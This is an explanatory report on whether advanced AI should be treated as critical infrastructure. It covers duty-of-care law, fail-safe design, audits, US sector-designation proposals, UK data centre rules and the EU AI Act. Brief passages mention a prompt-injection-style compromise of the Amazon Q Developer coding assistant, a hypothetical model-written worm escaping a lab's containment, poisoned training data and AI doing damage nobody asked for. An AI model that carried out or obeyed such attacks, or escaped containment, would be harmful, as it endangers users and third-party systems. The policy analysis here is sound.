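# Treating advanced AI as critical infrastructure: duty of care, fail-safes, audits and accountability

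## What critical infrastructure, duty of care and fail-safe mean

Governments use the term critical infrastructure for the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply, hospitals and payment networks. When one of these fails, many people suffer at once, so the organisations that run them must follow safety rules that do not apply to most businesses. Legislators, regulators and researchers now disagree over whether similar rules should apply to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The debate covers both the AI that utilities and banks build into their operations and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

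The terms in this debate come from infrastructure law, accident law and engineering, and people sometimes use the same term to mean different things.

### Two definitions of critical infrastructure

Congress wrote the U.S. definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section (42 U.S.C. 5195c) defines it as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Software can qualify because the definition includes virtual systems, but only if its loss would harm the nation, not just its owner's customers.

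Officials found the definition hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a federal list of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. Federal policy later shifted gradually from protecting particular assets to maintaining functions, such as supplying electricity even when a power station is down. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, which do not include AI.

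The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial to vital social functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. National authorities weigh how many users rely on the provider, how far other sectors depend on it, its market share, and whether customers have an alternative. An official applying those criteria to an AI supplier would count the hospitals and banks that use it and find out how quickly they could switch. The American wording gives much less guidance on how to make this assessment.

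### Three claims about AI and infrastructure

People who call AI critical infrastructure may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

One claim is that AI has become a component inside existing infrastructure. In August 2026 *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described energy companies that use AI to predict which grid equipment needs maintenance and to spot abnormal events, and financial institutions that have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade. The danger here is that a part gives a wrong reading or a wrong command, which is a familiar problem for engineers. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the infrastructure service, is already accountable for the other parts.

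A bolder claim is that AI services have themselves become infrastructure, as electricity did. *Mission critical* (2023), a British policy briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, called this plausible but far from guaranteed, and warned that a few companies might end up steering what could become central digital infrastructure. ARI thinks the change has largely happened. It cites surveys in which 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools daily in 2025 and 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week in 2024. Those figures show that AI is widely used, but not that people depend on it. A better test is what customers can still do when the service is unavailable. A programmer can work without a coding assistant for an afternoon, though more slowly, whereas a hospital that loses power for that long may lose patients.

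The remaining claim treats AI as a hazard to infrastructure. An attacker may use a model to break into a water utility, or an AI system may do damage that nobody asked for. ARI point to Anthropic's model Mythos, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. If attackers had the same ability, hospitals and utilities would have to rush to patch their systems. On this view, an AI company is more like a chemical plant upstream of a town than like the town's waterworks. People who never bought anything from the company may be at risk, even when its model works very well.

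The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. A country that depends on an AI service wants it to stay on, but if the same model also threatens the country, the country wants to be able to turn it off.

### Duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. In the United States and other common-law countries, it is part of negligence, the most general branch of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in America today.

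A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and real damage followed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates all four with a hypothetical case. Researchers at an AI company test a new model's capabilities by asking it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines around the world and damages them.

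Duty is probably the easiest element of negligence to establish here. A company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, and the owners of networked computers are foreseeable victims of a worm. Courts are less predictable when a criminal uses the company's product to cause the harm. Some states' courts might hold a developer responsible for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse of its model, and others might refuse, much as they have divided over the liability of gun manufacturers.

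Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and a jury usually decides what was reasonable. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a developer could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know about a commonly used safety technique, but the law would not expect it to have adopted research published last month. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one.

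To prove causation, the victims must show that the worm would not have reached them if the company had been careful, and that the link between the carelessness and their harm is not so remote or surprising that it would be unjust to make the company pay. This is fairly simple to show for a single worm with a known origin, but ordinary cases will be harder. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, for example, she may never learn that AI played any part.

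Courts count broken machines as damage, but Choi explains that they tend to dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits, because they fear unlimited liability. This is a problem for infrastructure, where an outage may make thousands of businesses lose a day's trade without injuring anyone. Ramakrishnan finds a similar gap when a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and wants courts to widen the duty of care to close it.

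### The Learned Hand test

The best-known answer to how much care is reasonable comes from a case about the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour. In January 1944, two men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted her lines and left them too weak to hold. Six barges drifted off together, a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant had gone ashore the evening before.

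Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

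B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without figures. He reasoned that barges were moving constantly in a crowded wartime harbour, the January days were short, and hurried work was likely to be careless. The court therefore held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear part of the loss from the sinking.

*Operational Agency* carries the formula over to AI, with B as the cost of safeguards such as content filters or human oversight.

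Suppose a frontier developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion accident. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million, twice the cost of the safeguard, and the company owes the precaution. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $100,000 and the company does not owe it. The break-even chance is 1 in 2,000. Real safeguards usually remove only part of a risk, and only that part should count. If the same $5 million safeguard cut the 1-in-1,000 risk by a quarter, it would reduce the expected loss by only $2.5 million, so the company would not owe it.

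So two experts can agree on the cost of a safeguard and the size of a disaster, but reach opposite conclusions about what the law requires because they disagree about how likely the disaster is. Harbour-masters had seen many barges break loose, but nobody has a comparable record for the worst accidents that frontier AI might cause. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a deeper problem than missing data, which is that nobody has yet imagined some of the possible events, so analysts cannot assign probabilities to them.

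AI companies have mostly worked around the gap by basing their published safety frameworks on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises extra precautions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. One framework describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which gives a rough value for L. But the framework attaches no probability to any particular risk, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0% for stating risk tolerance in numbers. Thresholds can also be vaguely worded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with biological weapons, is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

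Some researchers are trying to supply the numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its limits for misuse on expected harm, which is the same as Hand's P × L, and separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm AI adds. There was too little evidence to set a figure for biological risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could give a court both P and L. Such assessments might well show what a company had reason to foresee, but they are weaker as estimates of a rare catastrophe because there are no past catastrophes to check them against.

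Courts can decide negligence cases without doing this arithmetic. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards. When a legislature requires a specific precaution, the jury therefore has much less need to estimate P. This is one reason to write safety duties for AI into statutes rather than leave everything to lawsuits, though legislators then have to judge the risk themselves, with no better data than a jury would have.

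### Stopping safely and running on

A fail-safe design brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, usually by stopping it. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train without anyone having to act. The nearest equivalent in AI is a shutdown capability, the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a system on command.

An airliner that loses an engine over the ocean cannot use this approach. It has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps running in a reduced mode until the crew can land. Much infrastructure is more like the airliner than the train. Congress declared it national policy that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect", and the Congressional Research Service describes resilience as the ability to keep providing essential functions while some assets are under stress. If a hospital has rebuilt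 its emergency department around an AI service, switching off a faulty model removes one danger but creates another. The hospital needs a fallback, such as an older model, a simpler program, or staff who still know how to do the work by hand. Each of these costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and staff lose manual skills without practice.

Whether to shut down an AI system or keep its service running depends on which is more dangerous. A model that is attacking other people's computers should stop at once. If a model that forecasts electricity demand starts to forecast it badly, a simpler method should take over.

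Backups help only if they do not fail for the same reason as the system they replace. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards or users at once because they share a component. According to ARI, AI carries this risk because other sectors depend on models from a few providers, and a vulnerability in one model can spread through all the software built on it.

### Who checks, and who answers

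A self-assessment is a company's own account of its safety. Its staff know the system best and can examine any part of it, but they also have the most to lose if they find a problem. In a customer audit, the buyer inspects the supplier, as when a bank uses a contractual right to check a supplier's security. A large bank can insist on that right, but a small water utility has little leverage over a frontier developer, and neither has much reason to look for dangers to third parties. An independent audit is done by a body that the company does not control.

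An auditor's independence is a matter of degree, and a company that chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides which records to open keeps considerable influence over the result. Kierans and colleagues complained in 2025 that verifying frontier AI safety was left largely to the developers themselves, or to evaluators hired to test the finished product. Ramakrishnan gives a reason to think lawsuits alone will not fix this. A developer that investigates a new risk and records its findings creates evidence that a future plaintiff can use, so the fear of liability may discourage the research that would show how large P is. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts need the power to check.

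Finding a fault does not by itself make anyone answer for it. A company may be accountable to a regulator, which can set rules in advance and fine the company for breaking them even if no one was hurt. It may also be liable to victims, who can claim compensation only after an injury. Choi illustrates the difference with a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can issue a ticket, but there is no negligence without an injured person to bring the claim. A company that has obeyed every regulation can also still lose a negligence case, since courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

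A fine normally goes to the state and does not compensate the victims. Damages go to the victims, but a company can pay only what it has, and van der Merwe and colleagues stress that any part of a judgment beyond what the company owns adds nothing to its incentive to be careful. Legislatures can also impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless.

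Four questions follow for any law, proposal or accident that involves AI and infrastructure:

1. Who owes a duty of care, and to whom?
2. What must fail safely, and does safety there mean stopping or running on?
3. Who checks, and how far does the company under examination control the check?
4. Who answers for a failure, and do they answer to a regulator, to the victims or to both?

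## Proposals to make AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States

A U.S. president can add a whole industry to the official list of critical infrastructure sectors, which now has 16 entries. This is called sector designation. In 2026 an advocacy group proposed adding AI, and a think tank proposed adding only AI data centres, the buildings full of specialised computers that run AI models. Either step would bring AI companies substantial government help but would, by itself, require very little of them.

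### How the president designates a sector

Congress defined critical infrastructure, but presidents choose the sectors. The current list dates from April 2024, when President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). Each sector has a lead agency, formally called its sector risk management agency. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral who testified to a House subcommittee in April, described these agencies' job as helping owners and operators identify threats, evaluate risks and respond to incidents.

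| Lead agency under NSM-22 | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
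| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. By Montgomery's count, it has delegated nine of those to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the department in 2018. CISA also coordinates the work of all the other lead agencies, so most proposals for a new sector would put CISA in charge of it.

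In 2021 Congress told Homeland Security to review the list, and CISA proposed four tests for a new sector. In ARI's summary, a candidate passes if:

1. its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society;
2. disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety;
3. existing regulation and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector;
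4. it would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

CISA meant the tests to inform the president, who still makes the decision. It suggested evaluating two candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries that make products from living things), but Biden added neither to NSM-22.

### What ARI proposes

ARI defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems, and divides it into four parts. The "brains" are the models, including their weights, the learned numbers that store what a model can do. The "brawn" is the data centres and their hardware. The "building blocks" are chip design and manufacturing, and "benefit delivery" covers the platforms through which customers use the models.

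ARI cites surveys of programmers and civil servants, as well as examples of government dependence on AI. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to look for abnormalities in medical images, and customs officers use it to analyse patterns in border crossings. Federal AI contracts grew by almost 150 percent in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. In industry, Microsoft's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 30 percent of the company's code. ARI concedes that companies selling AI have a reason to give high estimates, though figures this old probably understate current use.

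ARI wants the president to sign a new memorandum that designates AI as a critical infrastructure sector and gives it a lead agency. The agency would work with companies on security standards and identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would study threats to the sector and share what they could with industry. The package also includes industrial support, such as faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president steer private production for national defence.

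Other parts of ARI's proposal require Congress to act. ARI asks Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies. It also wants Congress to fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### How AI does on the four tests

ARI's proposed sector is weakest on coherence. Its members share a function, since they all help to produce or deliver AI computation, but its boundary is very wide. ARI includes the fibre lines that connect AI data centres and the power generation on their sites, which already belong to the communications and energy sectors, so a single generator could have two lead agencies. Much of the rest overlaps with information technology. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt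 Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said that the government would one day cover frontier models at the very least, but might do so through the existing IT and telecommunications sectors.

Other critics doubt that AI is a single thing. On a podcast from Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, legal, policy and technical experts disagreed about whether AI is critical infrastructure, given its many uses. Electricity also has many uses and its producers still form a sector, so diversity of use can't settle the matter. But those producers all make the same product, unlike chip factories and chatbot companies. A sector limited to frontier developers and the data centres that serve them would be easier to defend.

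The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, goes further and argues that critical infrastructure policy is unfit for regulating AI at all, because almost anything can qualify under current directives. The old federal asset list, which included petting zoos, partly supports that complaint. But the complaint is mainly a reason to define what counts narrowly, which ARI hasn't done.

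ARI's usage figures do little to show that losing AI would be debilitating, which is the second test. Its strongest example is from July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The compromised version had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. One corrupted tool could have reached a very large number of programmers at once, which is the kind of common-cause failure that worries ARI. But this was a near miss, and ARI does not estimate which services would stop, or for how long, if a leading model went offline.

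This test concerns what happens to hospitals, banks and utilities when AI fails. Much of ARI's material on interdependence also covers the reverse, which is how AI would be affected if the power or the fibre failed. For example, losing 0.1 percent of the data packets in a network can stall a training run, which is expensive for the developer but debilitates nobody else.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that Iran hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones in March 2026, in the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. CyberScoop lists the strikes among attacks that disrupted critical internet services. Those facilities sell general cloud computing, though, so the damage is better evidence of dependence on the cloud than of dependence on AI models. Data centres can also endanger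 the electricity grid because they use so much power. According to the American Security Project, an attacker who manipulated the workload at one site could make demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts. That hazard would exist even if the computers weren't running AI, and electricity regulators already work on it.

ARI makes its strongest argument on the third test, the gap in governance. It says officials did not designate space and the bioeconomy because agencies already regulated them, while nobody has comparable authority over AI. It adds that AI faces threats that other sectors don't, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. Distillation fits this argument poorly, because a company whose model is copied by a competitor may lose a lot of money, but its customers still have a working service.

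The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the lead agencies' first assessments of AI risk in their sectors and found that none was complete. It urged Homeland Security to correct its guidance, including on how to identify potential risks and judge how serious they are. This is some independent support for a gap, because it suggests the existing sectors were not managing AI risk well. But ARI would give the problem to the same kind of agency, working under the same department.

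ARI's account of the space decision also leaves out that the officials' reasoning may apply to AI, although its own report contains the evidence. Senior officials said that a separate space sector made little sense because space was already so deeply embedded in many other sectors, and ARI describes AI in almost the same terms. Visner (2026), who chairs an industry group for space security, told the April hearing that all critical infrastructure depends on space, and that satellites provide timing for the power grid and timestamps for financial transactions. Space was not made a sector despite that dependence, so a similar dependence on AI may not be enough to justify an AI sector.

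Visner's group, the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is also relevant to the fourth test. Founded in 2019, it pools reports of threats to satellites. It has more than 120 members, a watch centre in Colorado, and agreements with several U.S. agencies and foreign governments, even though space is not a designated critical infrastructure sector. AI companies could set up a similar body now, without waiting for a designation.

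Companies cannot arrange their own legal protection when they confide in the government. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided it for nearly two decades. According to FDD (2026), the think tank where Montgomery works, CIPAC's meetings were exempt from rules that would have opened them to the public, so companies could discuss their weaknesses candidly. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Montgomery says sector leaders responded by cancelling meetings and refusing to share the findings of a cyber working group.

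Homeland Security introduced CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. CyberScoop reports that CISA manages it and appoints its members, and that one of its four types of council handles threats that cut across sectors. Smart Cities Dive notes that it lacks the liability protections that gave companies the confidence to share information under CIPAC. Hayden pointed out that CISA's director can use the programme to add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore bring OpenAI or Anthropic into the IT sector without a new designation, and AI companies would get most of the benefit considered in the fourth test.

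### A sector for data centres alone

The narrower proposal, to make data centres a sector, avoids the worst of the boundary problem because data centres are identifiable physical sites. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection heard testimony on the idea. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained that no one could say clearly which federal agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. ClearanceJobs, a news site for security professionals, reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the market.

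In June the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA. The sector would cover only the largest and most strategic sites, using a threshold from one of President Trump's executive orders. The think tank found that existing rules are patchy. For instance, cloud companies that host federal AI systems must meet federal standards for physical security, but those standards do not apply to the private operators who run most critical infrastructure. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. The think tank wants CISA to publish minimum cybersecurity standards. It also wants a permanent body to plan across water, energy, communications and data centres, because a data centre shuts down if it loses its cooling water.

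Its central aim is "continuity of compute", which means keeping data centres working through attacks and accidents. In the terms of the previous section, this would make AI fail-operational. The most robust design duplicates the whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and spare sites in other regions take over when one goes down. The report estimates that the extra investment needed by 2030 is at least $500 billion for building computing capacity and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

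A data centre sector would protect models from saboteurs, hackers and power cuts. It would do nothing about a model that gives a hospital bad advice or breaks into somebody's network, because securing a building doesn't change how the model inside it behaves. This proposal addresses only one of the three claims in the previous section, that AI services have become infrastructure. ARI's broader sector would include the developers, but most of ARI's recommendations also concern attacks on AI rather than harm done by it.

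The American Security Project suggests that Congress could pass H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, if the president does not act. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act to certain AI infrastructure projects. It might speed up data centre construction, but it probably would not substitute for a lead agency or security standards.

### What a designated company would have to do

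Industries designated as critical infrastructure get priority for government help. CyberScoop lists incident response, help with keeping operations going, cybersecurity software and tailored, real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. The threat intelligence may be the most useful of these to a frontier developer worried about foreign spies.

The duties that come with designation are much more limited. The Congressional Research Service describes the system as voluntary partnerships between agencies and companies, and says that federal initiatives often depend on whether private owners are willing and able to take part. An agency can bind a company only where a statute allows it, as federal electricity law does for grid reliability. The American Security Project writes that NSM-22 gives lead agencies authority to set minimum security requirements, which is too strong if it means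 that designation itself confers that power. ARI seems to accept that agencies need authority from Congress, because it separately asks Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the one partial exception. It will require covered companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, generally within 72 hours. The law applies to companies in the designated sectors, and CISA's rules determine which of them must report. Both ARI and the American Security Project see designation as the way to bring the AI industry under the law. In June 2026 the American Security Project still described the reporting requirements as forthcoming. Even once they apply, the act will only require companies to report attacks, not to prevent them.

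Designation would therefore not give a frontier developer a new duty of care to the public. It would not require the developer to build a shutdown capability or a fallback, or to undergo outside audits, and people harmed by the developer's carelessness would have the same rights as before. Designation might still matter indirectly in court if a lead agency and the industry agreed on security standards and a developer then ignored them.

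Experience in the existing sectors gives little reason to expect more from designating AI. Energy and water have been designated for many years, yet the American Security Project recounts that hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning" and that AI would bring its own coordination problems.

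Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in ClearanceJobs to what he described as a Washington habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". His company sells security services and might well gain from such machinery, but the condition of CISA supports his point.

### CISA's capacity and its rivals

Most of what designation offers infrastructure operators is help from CISA, but Montgomery testified that the agency was operating at less than half its capacity. By CISA's own assessment, 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant, and the president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $707 million. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that by November the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and had scaled back its help to operators.

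The cuts to CISA have a political background that creating an AI sector would not change. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the president associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. According to the Congressional Research Service, Homeland Security also told federal agencies in March 2025 to pass most of their critical infrastructure risk management to the states. A federal AI sector would go against that policy, and 50 state programmes seem poorly suited to overseeing a handful of companies with customers everywhere.

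Other departments may also want to lead the sector. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the ARI report with Terrence Kelly, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense as lead agency because it already coordinates across government. Hayden predicted a turf war, noting that the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy. Hayden had seen the attempt to create a space sector run into the same problem, since every agency must agree on who leads before the paperwork can go through.

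### No decision by late November 2026

Nick Andersen, the official best placed to press for an AI sector, once supported something close to it. In May 2025, as an executive at a private consultancy, Andersen urged Congress to designate AI companies "with national security relevance" as critical infrastructure, according to ICIT (2025), a think tank on whose industry council Andersen sat. Andersen later became CISA's acting director and has since moved away from organising the work by sector. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Andersen said the agency would concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Andersen wanted staff who could switch subjects from day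 to day.

Under that approach, CISA might well protect a few very important AI data centres, but it would have little need for a 17th sector with its own specialists.

The White House has shown more interest in putting AI into critical infrastructure than in designating it as critical infrastructure. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that on 29 September National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described plans to integrate AI into critical infrastructure to improve its cybersecurity, and urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there. This approach puts the burden of monitoring AI on the operators who use it and does not change the status of its developers.

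In October, CISA published a strategy that sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026). The White House then left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026). Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, to run CISA, and the Senate scheduled a confirmation hearing for 19 November.

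By then, the government had not publicly announced an AI or data centre sector. Hayden and Kolasky expect it to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure eventually, but neither gave CyberScoop a date.

### Britain named data centres first and is legislating duties second

The United Kingdom has already taken the narrower step of designating data centres as critical national infrastructure, which its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in September 2024. Total Telecom, a trade publication, reports that this gave them the same status as water, gas and electricity, and that Kyle promised better coordination with the government against cyber criminals and unexpected events. At that stage the British measure, like the American proposals, involved closer cooperation and no new obligations.

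The British government then asked Parliament to impose security obligations. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring larger data centres under the security rules that already govern British energy, water and transport operators. Their operators would have to manage risks to their systems, notify regulators of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches, regulators could fine a company up to £17 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A regulator could hold a data centre operator accountable for poor precautions even if no attack had succeeded. In the United States, designating a sector as critical infrastructure could not create that accountability without a new statute.

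The bill also has gaps. It would let regulators designate critical suppliers, the outside companies on which essential services depend. But according to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, designated suppliers would have no corresponding baseline duties, and the bill does not require anyone to be able to shut down a compromised AI system safely. The bill's data centre rules, like the American Security Project's plan, apply to the companies that run the data centres. A frontier developer that rents computing power from one of these companies would not take on the same duties merely by being a customer.

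## The EU AI Act's rules for AI that helps run power, water and traffic

The European Union's AI Act, published in its final form in July 2024, directly regulates how AI systems behave, unlike the American designation proposals. Companies that supply or use AI in certain parts of the power, water and traffic systems will have to meet safety requirements, and authorities will be able to fine them if they don't. The EU has postponed the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

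### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act places its most demanding requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. One way a system can qualify is by having a sensitive use listed in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

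Hospitals, banks and food suppliers can also be critical under the EU's directive on critical entities, but point 2 leaves them out. Some of their AI is high-risk for other reasons, such as being part of a medical device or scoring people for credit. Financial firms also have their own digital resilience law, DORA.

*Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself, or people's health, safety and property. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components that serve only cybersecurity do not count. The description is also limited to components that the infrastructure can function without. A pressure alarm fits because water still flows when the alarm is broken. An AI system that runs the pumps fits less well, although its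 failure could do more harm.

In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component, which makes the pump system easier to classify. The change was made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI that serves only efficiency, convenience or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

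The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, gives these examples:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
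| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | A pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | (no example) |
| Gas | (no example) | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | (no example) | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site | Forecasting demand; monitoring for cyberattacks; warning of outages |

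*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the result as a narrow gateway. Many common uses fall outside it, including predictive maintenance, one of ARI's main examples of AI in the energy industry.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the AI only helps inform the operator's decisions. The same control-room program could easily fit both descriptions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, which makes the distinction even harder to apply.

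The Commission also exempts AI that forecasts imbalances on the grid. It accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but considers the link between the forecast and the harm indirect. This reasoning may not hold under the new definition, which depends on what happens when the system fails. The Commission drafted its guidelines before the definition changed.

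The Act required the guidelines by February 2026, so they are late. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be law, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

A supplier can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The supplier must then document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and register the system, according to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the Act.

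### A water pressure controller under the Act

Suppose a software company sells a water utility an AI system that reads pressure sensors and adjusts pumps and valves. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can leave fire hydrants dry or let dirty water seep into the pipes. The controller is therefore very likely to be high-risk. Under the Act, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the utility is the deployer.

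Under Article 9, the provider must manage risk for as long as the product is in use. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before selling it. For example, a stuck sensor could always read low, so the controller keeps raising the pressure. The provider must eliminate such risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give the utility the information and training it needs.

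Article 9 requires the risk that remains to be acceptable but gives no figure, and the provider is the first to decide whether it is. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* reads the Act as requiring precautions that reflect the state of the art, whereas Learned Hand's test starts by comparing the cost of precautions with the expected harm.

Article 12 requires the controller to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the utility must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After a burst main, the logs could help investigators work out whether a sensor, the AI or a member of staff caused the pressure to rise.

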